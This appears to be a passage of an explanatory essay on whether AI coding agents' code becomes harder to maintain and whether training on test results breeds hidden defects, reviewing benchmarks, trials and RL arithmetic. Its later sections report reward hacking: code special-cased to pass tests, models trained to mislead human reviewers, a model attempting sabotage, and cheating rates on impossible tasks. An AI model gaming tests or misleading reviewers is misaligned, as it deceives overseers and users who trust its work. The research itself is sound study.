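In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) had 15 AI models write programs from scratch and then extend them as the requirements grew. The benchmark has 36 programs, each with three to eight rounds of requirements, for a total of 196 rounds. The model starts each round in a fresh session with the new requirements and its own earlier code. The requirements describe what the program must do and leave the internal design to the model. The model never sees the tests.

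One of the programs searches source code for patterns, and in the first round it only needs to search Python files. Later rounds add two more languages, more flexible patterns, automatic corrections and then three more languages. An agent that ties its first version closely to Python will have a lot to rewrite.

The researchers measured structure in two ways. Verbosity is the share of lines that either duplicate other code or match one of 137 wasteful patterns, such as a variable that the program uses only once. Erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. To calculate it, they give each function a "mass":

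mass = complexity × √(lines of code)

Complexity here is roughly one plus the number of points where the code chooses between paths. Erosion is the mass of functions with a complexity above 10 divided by the mass of all functions.

Suppose a program has one large function with a complexity of 20 and 100 lines, so its mass is 20 × √100 = 200. It also has eight small functions with a complexity of 5 and 25 lines each. Each has a mass of 5 × √25 = 25, for a total of 200, so erosion is 200/400, or 0.50. A new requirement then needs four more decisions. If the agent adds them to the large function, along with 21 more lines, that function's mass becomes 24 × √121 = 264 and erosion rises to 264/464, or 0.57. If the agent writes a ninth small function instead, erosion falls to 200/425, or 0.47.

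Erosion rose in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 rose from 3.6 to 23.7. Most of the growth in verbosity came from duplication, which increased by 96%, while the frequency of the wasteful patterns barely increased.

Claude Opus 4.7's work on a program called forge shows how this happens. The program manages records such as blueprints, and its main function reads the user's command and decides what to do. Over eight rounds, that function grew from 38 lines to 240 and its complexity rose from 13 to 92. The first version used a standard Python component to read the options that a user types after a command. By the last round, the model had replaced the component with handwritten code along these lines:

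```
if option == "--role":
    role = next_word
elif option.startswith("--role="):
    role = option[len("--role="):]
```

The two branches handle two ways of typing the same option, `--role admin` and `--role=admin`. The function repeats this pair for seven options, although one short helper could have handled all seven. If someone later wants the program to reject empty values, they may have to make the same edit 14 times.

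### Comparison with human-written projects

Orlanski and colleagues applied both measures to 473 public Python projects, sampling up to 30 commits from each project's history:

| Measure | Agents' programs | Human-written projects |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Share in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |
| Share in which verbosity rose | 75.5% | 68% |

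Only 18 of the 473 human projects were more verbose than the average agent program. But verbosity rose in human projects nearly as often as in agents' programs, so this part of the decline is common in software generally.

The two groups also differ in ways unrelated to who wrote the code. The agents wrote small programs from scratch, and much of the code in such programs reads and routes commands. The human projects include large libraries maintained for years. The list of wasteful patterns draws partly on agent-written code, so it may miss bad habits that are more typical of people. The researchers also report that erosion grew five times as fast per step in the agents' programs, but a step there is a whole round of new features. In the human projects, a step is the gap between two sampled commits, which could cover much less or much more work.

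### Asking for better code

The researchers tried two prompts on three OpenAI models. One listed bad habits to avoid, such as oversized functions and needless checks. The other told the model to plan first, write a simple solution and then tidy it up. With GPT-5.5, the list of bad habits cut average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21 and verbosity from 0.32 to 0.21. In most cases the code started out better but still got worse from round to round. Only GPT-5.4 with the list of bad habits improved its code between the first round and the last. Both prompts raised the cost of each round, by about 12% on average.

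The cleaner code was no more likely to be correct. With the list of bad habits, GPT-5.5 passed every test in 18 of 196 rounds, down from 29 without it. The count fell by three for GPT-5.4 and stayed the same for GPT-5.3 Codex. Each figure comes from a single run, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

Orlanski and colleagues also checked whether erosion in one round predicted a lower pass rate or higher cost in the next. Its correlation with pass rate was −0.018, where 0 means no relationship and −1 or 1 a perfect one. Its correlation with cost was weak, at 0.167. The number of lines predicted both better, with correlations of −0.212 for pass rate and 0.502 for cost. Longer programs therefore tended to be more expensive to extend, but agents did about equally well whether the complexity was concentrated or spread out.

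Faults from earlier rounds mattered more. GPT-5.5, the best model, passed all the tests for the new requirements in 28.1% of rounds, but passed those and all the earlier tests in only 14.8%. In nearly half of the rounds where it passed the new tests, at least one earlier test failed.

### One task from two starting points

A later task can fail because it is hard or because the code it starts from is bad. In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026), Pan, Zhang and colleagues separate these causes by running each later task twice. Their benchmark, SWE-Maintain, contains 100 sequences of three changes that developers originally made to 50 real Python projects. An agent attempts the second and third tasks once from the developers' earlier changes and once from its own:

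| Earlier changes by | Code before task 1 | Code before task 2 | Code before task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Original project | Plus the developers' first change | Plus the developers' first two changes |
| The agent | Original project | Plus the agent's first change | Plus the agent's first two changes |

The agent, the instructions and the hidden tests are the same in both runs, so the starting code is the only planned difference. The researchers replayed the developers' changes in order and kept only sequences in which the earlier tests still passed after each change, except for a few tests that a later change deliberately made obsolete. So if an earlier test fails in the agent's version, the agent's code caused the failure.

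Pan and colleagues tested five coding systems with two AI models each, for a total of 1,996 pairs of runs. Agents solved the new task 5.6 percentage points less often when they started from their own code (95% interval: 4.1 to 7.2 points). When the earlier tests also had to pass, the loss from starting with their own code was 14.0 points, from 33.6% to 19.6%. Both losses appeared in all ten combinations of system and model. On the first task, where both runs in a pair start from identical code, the results differed by only 1.8 points, in the opposite direction, so chance is unlikely to explain the losses.

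The loss on new tasks also grew, from 4.0 points on the second task to 7.2 on the third. The best combination kept everything working through all three tasks in only 24% of the sequences.

### Most of the loss came from faults already present

To find the source of the loss, the researchers split the pairs according to whether the agent's starting code passed all the earlier tests. Success in the third and fourth columns means passing both the new and the earlier tests:

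| Agent's starting code | Pairs | Success from developers' code | Success from agent's code | Difference in points | Difference on the new task alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails an earlier test | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −21.9 | −7.6 |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | +2.3 | −1.4 |
| Passes them, and the next task is not already solved | 619 | 54.3% | 57.0% | +2.7 | −1.1 |

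In about two-thirds of the pairs, the agent started from code that was already failing. Agents almost never repaired the old fault, since nobody had asked them to and they couldn't see the hidden tests that exposed it. This explains part of the 21.9-point difference, because an unrepaired fault counts as a failure whatever the agent does next. But agents also did worse on the new task itself.

One example comes from python_unidiff, a project that reads lists of changes between two versions of a file. The first task was to let it read such a list from text. The agent split the text into lines but dropped the line endings, and the hidden tests failed. The next task was to let another part of the project accept text. The agent did this correctly when it started from the developers' code, but copied its earlier mistake when it started from its own.

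Pairs with inherited failures account for roughly 92% of the net loss on new tasks. The table's last column gives a loss of 7.6 points for these 1,349 pairs, which is about 103 unsolved tasks, and 1.4 points for the other 647 pairs, which is about nine.

When the agent's code passed all the earlier tests and had not already solved the next task, it was as good a starting point as the developers' code. The difference was 2.7 points in favour of the agent's code (95% interval −0.5 to +6.1), so any disadvantage on this measure is probably small. On the new task alone, the difference was −1.1 points (−3.8 to +1.6), so a small disadvantage is still possible. Agents that succeeded from both starting points used about the same amount of computing in each case.

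This implies that the measured loss came mostly from behaviour that was already wrong, and much less from poor structure. Broader tests could have caught that behaviour before anyone built on it, but the benchmark carries the agent's change over to the next task even when the change fails its own hidden tests. A team with good tests would reject many of those changes and lose less than 5.6 points. The 647 pairs with passing code are closer to what such a team would accept.

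### How far the inference goes

Only some of the inherited failures in the experiment resembled latent defects. In 28% of them, the agent had produced no valid change, so the work was missing. Another 26% had missing names, or functions that expected different inputs. Some of that code may have worked under a different name from the one the tests required, like the pylint solution without `get_annotation`. In 38%, the code ran but gave wrong results, which is closest to a latent defect. When all the inherited failures were of this kind, agents still solved the new task 4.4 percentage points less often (interval 1.0 to 7.7).

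The split also sorts tasks by difficulty. Starting from the developers' code, agents succeeded more than twice as often on tasks where their own code had passed the earlier tests, so the reassuring result comes from easier tasks. Code that fails tests may also be poorly structured, so poor structure could cause some of the loss in the other group. The experiment can't separate the effect of structure from the effect of the failures there.

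Real projects go through far more than three tasks. The median project had 1,744 lines of Python, and the developers' median change touched 17 lines in one file. In 55 of the 200 later tasks, the new work didn't depend on the earlier changes. A poor design has little chance to cause trouble under these conditions, because an agent can read much of the project and rarely has to change the same function many times.

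Even so, the experiment includes a change that passed its tests and caused failures two tasks later. In the parse_crontab project, the agent had to make old code run on Python 3, which no longer has the xrange function. The developers defined xrange once for the whole file, while the agent replaced it only in the places that the task used. Both versions passed the tests for that task and the next. Code that the project added later also used xrange, and in the agent's version 8 of 10 tests then failed with a NameError, the same error that the missing variable in Firecrawl causes. The comparison is a little unfair to the agent, because the people who wrote the later code could rely on the developers' definition.

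Pan and colleagues also examined properties of the earlier change, such as its size, its complexity and how many other parts of the project depended on it. None of these predicted the cases where an agent failed when building on its own code but succeeded when building on the developers', although there were only 36 such cases. The opposite result, where an agent succeeded only when building on its own code, was more likely if the agent's earlier change had been simpler than the developers', which hints that structure matters.

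*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) is less reassuring. It compares agents' code with human code through chains of two pull requests, and finds that agents' code causes problems that compound as later changes reuse or extend it. These problems often come from subtle differences in behaviour, and complexity and verbosity don't fully explain them. Pan and colleagues identify the same source. Tests can miss such differences, so passing the earlier tests isn't proof that code is safe to build on.

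In SWE-Maintain, the next maintainer is always the same agent. An agent may find its own style easy to follow and can read a long function in seconds. A person inheriting the same code might struggle with it, so the result may not apply to human teams.

### When people make the next change

*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) reports the first randomised trial of how easily other developers can extend AI-assisted code. In the first stage, volunteers added a feature to a small Java website for finding recipes. Of the 76 valid solutions, 39 came from people who used AI tools and 37 from people who didn't. In the second stage, 75 new people each received one of these solutions at random and added another feature without AI. Almost all the participants were professional developers.

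Those who extended AI-assisted code took a median of 136 minutes, compared with 173 minutes for the other group. The 95% interval for this 37-minute difference runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower with AI-assisted code. If the two kinds of code were equally easy to extend, chance would produce a difference at least this large more than half the time. The finished code was about equally good in both groups. It scored 8.49 and 8.44 on a ten-point scale of code quality, and tests covered about 70% of it.

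The trial could easily have missed a real slowdown. The researchers calculated that they needed 128 participants in the second stage to detect a medium-sized effect reliably. With 75, they had a 57% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect and only a 17% chance of detecting a small one. The times are also rough because about half of the participants across the two stages took breaks, and the researchers relied mostly on those participants' own estimates.

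Dropouts could also hide a difference. The researchers assigned 225 people to the second stage, and only a third submitted a valid solution. Some of the others may never have started, but any who gave up because the code was confusing are missing from the completion times.

Random assignment made the second-stage developers comparable, but not the first-stage developers who wrote the code they received. In the first stage, people who already liked working with AI used it, and that group included more Java beginners. Any difference between the two kinds of code could therefore be partly due to who wrote it.

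Borg and colleagues published the journal version in 2026, but they collected the data between October 2024 and January 2025. Most AI users worked with GitHub Copilot or ChatGPT, and the researchers saw nobody hand the whole task to an autonomous agent. The trial is therefore better evidence about people working with an assistant than about code that an agent writes mostly on its own.

### Why complexity can rise without a measured slowdown

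Complexity rose more often in the AI-assisted code in this trial, although no slowdown appeared. During the second stage, an already complex method (a function in Java) became more complex in 22 of the 40 AI-assisted solutions (55%), compared with 11 of the 35 written without AI (31%). Many AI-assisted solutions handled several search conditions in one method, and the new developers added another condition to it. But the developers working on AI-assisted code also removed complex methods more often, and the solutions written without AI had more of a different code smell, so the overall quality scores were almost equal.

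Adding a condition to a busy method is often the quickest way to finish, but it makes the method harder for whoever changes it next. The trial timed people while they were adding this complexity. Any slowdown it causes would appear in a third stage, which nobody has run.

A real slowdown can also be too small to detect. Suppose a developer spends 20 minutes of a two-hour task reading the search method, and extra complexity makes the reading take 25% longer. She loses five minutes, about 4% of the total. Many people in this trial spent far longer than that setting up their computers or learning an unfamiliar Java framework. The same 25% would be much more noticeable in a large system where developers spend most of the day reading code.

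Complexity scores are also an imperfect guide to difficulty because they are based on the number of branches in the code, not how hard it is to understand. The seven repeated pairs in forge add a lot to its score, but a reader who understands one pair understands them all. A delivery function with twenty interacting exceptions could have a lower score and be much harder to change safely.

If complexity were already causing agents to fail, reducing it should raise their success rate. *Metrics-in-the-Loop* (2026) tests this by giving agents reports on overly complex functions while they work. On SlopCodeBench, the agents edited 87% to 94% of the flagged functions and kept erosion at or below 0.022 throughout, but correctness did not improve. One possible reason is that the benchmark's programs are far smaller than real codebases, so poor structure has not had time to do much damage. Another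 is that many failures, such as the one-line December fault, come from misread requirements or missed cases in code that is already simple.

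## How could training on test results push costs past the point where graders look?

Training on test results increases hidden defects if careless code passes the tests more often than careful code, or if the model learns to satisfy the tests without doing the task. If careless and careful code pass equally often, training makes neither more common. If careful code passes more often, training reduces hidden defects as a side effect. Only experiments can show whether training causes latent defects in practice.

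### From the reward to the hidden cost

Suppose an AI company trains a model on the online shop's invoice task. The model writes eight versions of the download, and the hidden tests request March and a few other months, but not December. Each version gets a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails.

This kind of training usually bases rewards on tests. Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 50 papers in *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* and found that researchers mainly reward models for code that runs correctly when the task is writing new code, resolving an issue or repairing a program. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes a reasoning model from the company DeepSeek, reports the same approach for programming-contest problems, with a fixed set of test cases for each. Companies publish few details about how they train their strongest models, so their graders may check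 more than whether the code runs correctly.

The failed December download, the copied tax calculation and the query that leaks other customers' invoices all cause trouble only after the grading horizon, which here is the end of the test run. A version with all three faults earns the same reward of 1 as a version with none, so training does not directly reduce them, though it can indirectly make them more or less common.

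### The same problem outside programming

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argues that trial and error is powerful for any goal that people can easily measure over a short time. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Trial and error works less well for helping Bob decide whether electing Alice would lead to the kind of society he wants, because no quick result shows which advice was good. Christiano draws the same contrast between reducing reported crimes and preventing crime, and expects machine learning to widen the gap between the two kinds of goal. Code has a similar gap between passing today's tests and staying sound for years. The essay also predicts that society could gradually lose control of its future, but the argument about code doesn't depend on that much larger claim.

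*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) describes a version of the problem in which a reward covers only part of the relevant time or space. For example, a city that measures traffic speed only on its highways may push congestion onto local streets. The grading horizon likewise restricts the reward in time. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) points out that economists have studied related problems for decades, in cases where an employer can observe only part of what a worker does and pays for the part that is easy to measure.

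### Would people notice and correct the problem?

The standard objection is that developers read samples of their models' code, test models before release and hear from customers. If a model kept writing download code that failed in December, someone would notice, add a December test to the grader and train the next model with it. A company can also run much slower checks when deciding whether to release a model than when grading millions of training attempts.

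Christiano accepts part of this. The essay predicts that people will recognise such problems and improve their measures "for a while", until the systems become too complex to correct in this way. In a comment on the essay, Christiano adds that an AI learning to tamper with its sensors would probably show early hints of it, which a weaker AI could recognise and penalise.

The objection also has some theoretical support. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses a mathematical model in which a person gives a robot a goal that omits some of what the person values. Under certain conditions, a goal that never changes eventually leaves the person far worse off than at the start. The robot can be useful if the person revises the goal at regular intervals. But each revision depends on the current state of the world, including what the goal omits, and latent defects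 are costs that people can't yet see.

Delay therefore weakens the objection. Code written during training is rarely used again after the test run, so most of the problems it would cause later never occur, and nobody can learn from them. A reviewer can read a sample of attempts but may miss the same faults the tests missed.

Customers' use of the code does reveal faults, but late. If a fault takes six months to surface and the company trains a new model every two months, the company will have trained three more models with the same grader by the time anyone finds it. The developer who repairs the fault may not know that an AI wrote the line, let alone which model, and has little reason to tell the company. Structural defects may never lead to a complaint.

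Incentives can also make problems harder to see. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, an essay on AI safety, describes a software executive who rewards staff for reducing the number of error messages. Staff fix some problems, but others just stop producing messages. The dashboard improves while customers' experience gets worse, and the hidden problems go uncorrected because nobody sees them. Code that ignores errors, like the data-loading code in ArchiveBox, could similarly pass tests while hiding problems.

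The objection is still strong for faults that people already understand. Programmers have known about SQL injection for decades, so they can test for it without waiting for a break-in. The objection is weaker for unfamiliar faults and for design problems whose severity depends on how a project develops.

### Indifference, trade-off and reward hacking

Even if nobody corrects the grader, hidden faults don't necessarily become more common. That depends on how they affect a model's chance of passing.

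Indifference means that a fault doesn't affect whether the code passes. The shop's database query passes the March test with or without the placeholder, and both versions take about the same effort. Training on that test therefore doesn't push the model to change its habit, which may come from the human code it learned from.

Passing tests conflicts with writing careful code when careless code passes more often. An agent that moves the tax calculation into a shared function has to edit the checkout page, where a mistake could break a test that used to pass. Copying the calculation avoids that risk because the checkout page stays unchanged. Strict input validation may also reject an unusual value that a hidden test uses. Careful work can take more steps too, and an agent with a limited number of steps may run out before it finishes.

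Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that when the things people value compete for limited resources, optimisation that settles on a final state drives everything the goal omits to its lowest possible level. In their example, the goal of an online content recommendation system counts advertising revenue and engagement quality, but not content diversity or community well-being. The total value to the designers rises at first, then falls as the system sacrifices diversity and well-being.

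Coding doesn't always involve such competition, since a placeholder takes almost no effort. But care sometimes lowers the success rate, as when Claude Sonnet 4 solved fewer SusVibes tasks after being asked to look for likely weaknesses first.

In reward hacking, the model writes code that targets the test. For instance, the code might return three invoices for the test's invented customer and none for anyone else, whereas a careless but genuine solution would still give most customers their invoices. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of methods for improving AI-written code, notes that code special-cased to a test counts as correct even though nobody could maintain it.

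In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) define reward hacking more broadly. They call a measure hackable if a change in behaviour could raise the measured score while lowering the true value. This definition includes trade-offs, and almost every imperfect measure meets it if the system can choose among all possible behaviours, so a hackable measure makes harm possible but not certain.

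Only trade-offs and reward hacking make hidden faults more common in the code that passes.

### How the reward becomes a push

The arithmetic of a widely used training method makes these differences concrete. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, in which a model makes several attempts at the same task and training compares them with one another. Each attempt receives a score called its advantage:

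advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much the rewards in the group vary. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose 6 of the 8 invoice downloads pass. The mean reward is 6/8, or 0.75, and the standard deviation is √(0.75 × 0.25), or about 0.433. Each pass has an advantage of (1 − 0.75)/0.433 = +0.58, and each failure has (0 − 0.75)/0.433 = −1.73. A passing version gets +0.58 whether or not it leaks other customers' invoices. DeepSeekMath's method applies the same advantage to every token of an attempt, so training reinforces the line that causes the leak as strongly as it reinforces the rest.

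For pass-or-fail rewards, Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, writes the advantages in terms of the pass rate p. A pass gets √((1 − p)/p) and a failure gets −√(p/(1 − p)). For groups of eight, this gives:

| Attempts that pass | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

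Rare passes and rare failures both have a strong effect on training. If all eight attempts pass, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026), which uses the same formula, points out that a group with equal scores adds nothing to training, however many of its attempts were wrong. If all eight downloads pass but leak invoices, the model learns nothing from them.

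Some methods subtract the mean but don't divide by the standard deviation, according to *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026). With six passes, the advantages would then be +0.25 and −0.75, which changes the size of the push but not its direction.

### Four careless attempts and four careful ones

Now suppose four of the eight attempts are careless and four are careful. All four careless attempts pass. Two of the careful ones fail because their stricter checks reject an input that the tests use. Six attempts pass in total, so the advantages are again +0.58 for each pass and −1.73 for each failure.

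Every careless attempt gets +0.58, while the careful attempts average (0.58 + 0.58 − 1.73 − 1.73)/4, or about −0.58. Training therefore makes carelessness more likely, even though two careful attempts passed and got the same credit as the careless ones.

The total number of passes can stay at six while the effect disappears or reverses:

| Careless attempts that pass | Careful attempts that pass | Average advantage, careless | Average advantage, careful | Effect of training |
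|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | +0.58 | −0.58 | More careless code |
| 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 0 | 0 | No push either way |
| 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 | −0.58 | +0.58 | More careful code |

The last row is realistic too. An agent that reads the shop's existing code first may pass more tests because it understands how the shop stores dates. It may also find the shared tax function and use it instead of writing a copy. Training on the tests then strengthens the habit of reading first, so duplication falls even though no test checks for it. Pan and colleagues saw a similar effect in the video game Riverraid. They rewarded AI players for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, although the true goal was to score points. Larger models survived longer and passed more checkpoints, which also earned them points.

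*Goldilocks RL* (2026) derives the general rule behind these cases. The update is proportional to the difference between the average passing attempt and the average failing one. For a single trait, such as carelessness, this roughly means:

push = √(p(1 − p)) × (share of passes with the trait − share of failures with the trait)

In the first row of the table, four of the six passes are careless and neither of the failures is, so the push towards carelessness is 0.433 × (0.67 − 0), or about +0.29. Suppose instead that five of the six passes contain a hidden security hole, and so do both failures. The hole is then less common among the passes, so training pushes slightly against it, even though most of the code it rewards is insecure.

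Even if careless and careful code have the same true pass rate of 75%, the split in the first row will occur by chance in about one group in 15. The opposite split is just as likely, so the two tend to cancel out over many groups. But a real difference in pass rates, even a small one, can build up over a long training run.

### More holes without any push towards them

A reward that treats all passing programs alike keeps the proportion of faulty code among them the same, but the amount of faulty code can still grow as more programs pass. Mroueh proves that, in an idealised version of GRPO, training changes a program's probability only according to whether it passes. If a passing program with a fault was three times as likely as a passing program without one before training, it is still three times as likely afterwards.

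Suppose that out of every 100 attempts at a task, 60 fail, 30 work but have a security hole, and 10 work and are safe. If training raises the pass rate from 40% to 90% and the ratio of insecure to safe working code stays the same, 67.5 attempts in 100 will work but have a hole, and 22.5 will work and be safe. The insecure share of the working code is still 75%, but a team that merges whatever passes will merge more than twice as many holes, along with more than twice as many working features.

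Whether the team is better off depends on how much a security hole costs. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that cleans three rooms and gets one point for each. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 to the owner, any two rooms are worth more than any one, so counting rooms never favours a worse result. If the last room is worth 3 instead, cleaning it alone is better than cleaning the other two, but earns fewer points. Pass-or-fail tests can also rank a worse result higher. If a leak would cost the shop more than the download is worth, a version that fails its tests and is rejected is better than one that passes with the hole.

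Mroueh's proof assumes that training can adjust the probability of each program separately. Real models learn general habits, so a habit that helps on one task may spread to others, where it could do harm or good.

GRPO isn't completely neutral either. DeepSeekMath's version averages over the tokens in each attempt, so a failure's −1.73 lowers each token's probability less if the attempt is long. This fits a finding cited in *Beyond Passing Tests* that GRPO makes responses longer, especially incorrect ones. A response can include reasoning as well as code, so a longer response doesn't necessarily contain a longer program.

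### Why no intention is needed

A model can learn to write code with hidden defects without aiming to cause harm. If its reward depends only on the test run, the reward is the same whether or not the December download later fails or an attacker reads the invoices. Training therefore gives the model no reason to cause these failures or to prevent them. Careless habits can spread simply because they appeared in code that passed more tests.

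Reward hacking may involve something closer to planning, since a model can reason explicitly about what the tests check and how to satisfy them. Even then, the model is rewarded for passing the tests, and any later harm adds nothing to the reward. Someone who reads the model's reasoning for signs of deceit might catch it recognising the test customer, but would probably find nothing suspicious in a copying habit that training had strengthened because copied code passed more often.

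## Does the evidence show that training causes the hidden defects?

The evidence shows that training causes hidden defects only in small models. After training on test results alone, these models became far more likely to write one well-known kind of security hole. In the largest of them, other faults remained about as common among working programs as before the training. No published experiment has isolated the effect of this training on code written by the much larger models that companies sell.

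### One model before and after training

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*. They used an open coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder, in three sizes, the largest with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They wanted to develop a reward that counts flaws as well as results on unit tests, which check small pieces of a program. For comparison, they trained copies of each model with a reward based only on unit tests. They then checked the code the models wrote for new tasks with unit tests and, separately, with static analysis.

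The tasks came from three sets. SafeSQL contains database queries that a careless programmer could leave open to SQL injection, the attack on the online shop's invoice query. SecCodePLT+ covers 17 kinds of security weakness. APPS+ consists of programming puzzles, and its quality check looks for problems such as a function that doesn't declare what type of value it returns. The table shows the results for the largest model, with the study's percentages converted to counts:

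| Task set | Working before training | Of these, no flaw detected | Working after training | Of these, no flaw detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeSQL (85 tasks) | 55 | 50 (91%) | 74 | 3 (4%) |
| SecCodePLT+ (164 tasks) | 49 | 18 (37%) | 128 | 47 (37%) |
| APPS+ (519 tasks) | 306 | 56 (18%) | 346 | 63 (18%) |

The results in the bottom two rows are what we would expect if training neither favored nor discouraged hidden flaws. The model solved more tasks, and the share of its working code that was flawless stayed the same. On SecCodePLT+, the number of working programs with a detected flaw still rose from 31 to 81 because more programs worked.

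Indifference can't explain the first row. Before training, the model nearly always wrote safe queries when its code worked, and afterwards it almost never did. All three model sizes changed in the same direction. Among all SafeSQL programs, working or not, the share without a detected flaw fell from 54% to 5% for one of the two smaller models and from 46% to 8% for the other. Training therefore probably didn't settle on the unsafe habit by accident. It is more likely that unsafe queries passed the tests more often. Yao and colleagues don't explain why, but a query with several optional search conditions may be easier to get right by joining pieces of text than by keeping a list of placeholders in order.

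On SecCodePLT+, the share of working code that was flawless also fell in the two smaller models, from 39% to 27% and from 29% to 12%. But these models had written only 46 and 21 working programs before training, so the drops could be due to chance.

The experiment shows that training on tests alone can make hidden security holes much more common, but it is weak evidence of how often that happens. The training tasks, only 339 for SafeSQL, closely resembled the test tasks. A commercial model trains on a far wider range of work, where an unsafe shortcut might help less. The researchers also built their own flaw detector and designed it to miss as few flaws as possible, so it probably flags some safe code.

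### Slow code, and a reward without tests

Ordinary tests also ignore speed. *RLPF* (Jing, Cui and colleagues, 2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on tasks where running time matters, and rewarded one version only for correct output. On 306 new tasks, the share of that version's programs that were correct rose from 11.1% to 50.0%, and the share that were both correct and faster than a simple reference solution rose from 8.2% to 31.7%.

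After training, the number of programs that were correct but no faster than the reference rose from about 9 to 56, and their share of all correct programs rose from 26% to 37%. But the untrained model produced only 34 correct programs, too few for a reliable comparison, and the trained model solved harder tasks, on which speed may be harder to achieve. The result is consistent with training in which speed is not a factor.

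Another experiment suggests that whether reinforcement learning damages security depends on what it rewards. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026) describes a system that rewards a model for secure code. In one test, the researchers removed the security part of the reward and trained again. The remaining reward was mostly for keeping programs close in length to the model's original answers. The model then wrote secure code for 48.1% of the prompts, compared with 47.6% before any training. This run had no tests to pass, so it serves as a rough control for the SafeSQL result, in which security collapsed when the reward favoured passing tests. However, the two studies used different tasks and training methods.

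### Two rewards at industrial scale

Only one published comparison uses a model close to the size of a commercial one. In *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL*, Dong, Zhao and colleagues at Xiaomi (2026) started two training runs from the same saved copy of a 310-billion-parameter model. One run rewarded every passing solution equally. In the other, an AI grader ranked the passing solutions, and the higher-ranked ones received more of the credit.

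After both versions had trained for 28 steps, Claude Opus 5 reviewed their solutions to 30 programming tasks without being told which version had written each one. It judged how well each solution fitted the problem, whether it changed more than necessary and whether it followed the project's conventions. On a five-point scale, the version trained only on tests averaged 3.70, and the version trained with quality ranking averaged 4.03. When both versions' solutions to a task passed, Claude usually preferred the one from the version trained with quality ranking.

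So the choice of reward affected the quality of the code. But the study reports no score for the model before either run, so training on tests alone may have lowered quality, left it unchanged or raised it by less than the other reward did. The timing also favours the ranked version, because by step 28 the tests-only run was breaking down, and its pass rate on this kind of task had fallen from 58.5% to 50.2% in eight steps. The reviewer scored failed attempts too, so some of the gap could reflect that breakdown. The reviewer also used the same five criteria as the grader in training, which would favour a model that had learned to satisfy them.

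### Wrong programs that reviewers accepted

These experiments used automated judges, but an earlier one tested whether training also makes wrong code harder for people to catch. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) began with a 7-billion-parameter coding model trained on correct solutions to programming puzzles. Each puzzle came with 34 tests on average, but they trained the model further with a reward based only on the two simplest. They chose this reward because reviewers in a pilot study usually checked programs with two or three simple tests of their own.

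In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people's ratings shape the reward. The programming part of the study used no such ratings in training. It is an experiment in outcome-graded training with a very limited test suite.

Ten students with Python experience then judged programs the model wrote before and after the training, without knowing which were which. They had ten minutes for each program and could write and run their own tests. Training raised the share of programs they accepted by 14.3 percentage points, but the share that was correct barely changed. On puzzles that both versions of the model got wrong, the students accepted 29.6% of the programs from before training and 47.9% of those from after.

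The students were no less careful with the later programs, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds on average, compared with 540) and writing slightly more tests. But wrong programs from the trained model could pass all of a student's three to five tests, while those from the untrained model typically failed the first test. One program passed every test its reviewer wrote but only 26.8% of the puzzle's full test set. The trained model's wrong programs also had fewer helper functions and more branches, which made them harder to check by reading.

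Wen and colleagues strengthened this result with a second training run, which started from the same model but rewarded it for passing all of a puzzle's tests. Correctness rose, and wrong programs misled the reviewers much less often. The two runs differed in how much the grader checked, so the first run's thin tests probably caused most of the harm.

The reviewer result is still fragile, because there were only ten reviewers and the rise in their error rate barely reached statistical significance (p = 0.049). The reward was also modeled on these reviewers' habits, so a maintainer who checks other things might be harder to mislead. Later experiments, including those at Xiaomi and by Yao and colleagues, scored the code automatically, so it is unclear whether today's agents would mislead experienced maintainers in the same way.

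### What companies report about cheating on tests

AI companies have published evidence that models can learn to cheat in coding tasks. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a model had learned to reward hack in coding environments that the company uses for real training. The model then misbehaved in other ways, including attempting sabotage. The researchers had first given it information about ways to cheat, so the study doesn't show how often models would discover them in ordinary training.

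A later experiment, *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, left out that preparation and used reinforcement learning alone. The model learned to cheat in some contexts and sometimes found new ways to cheat in unfamiliar environments. But the habit spread very little beyond seeking reward, so cheating on tests doesn't always lead to wider misbehaviour.

Companies also measure cheating directly by giving models coding problems that have no honest solution. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's system card (safety report) for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model cheated in 37.5% of cases, or 20.0% when told not to cheat. The earlier Claude Opus 4.6 cheated in 45.0% of cases without that instruction and 37.5% with it.

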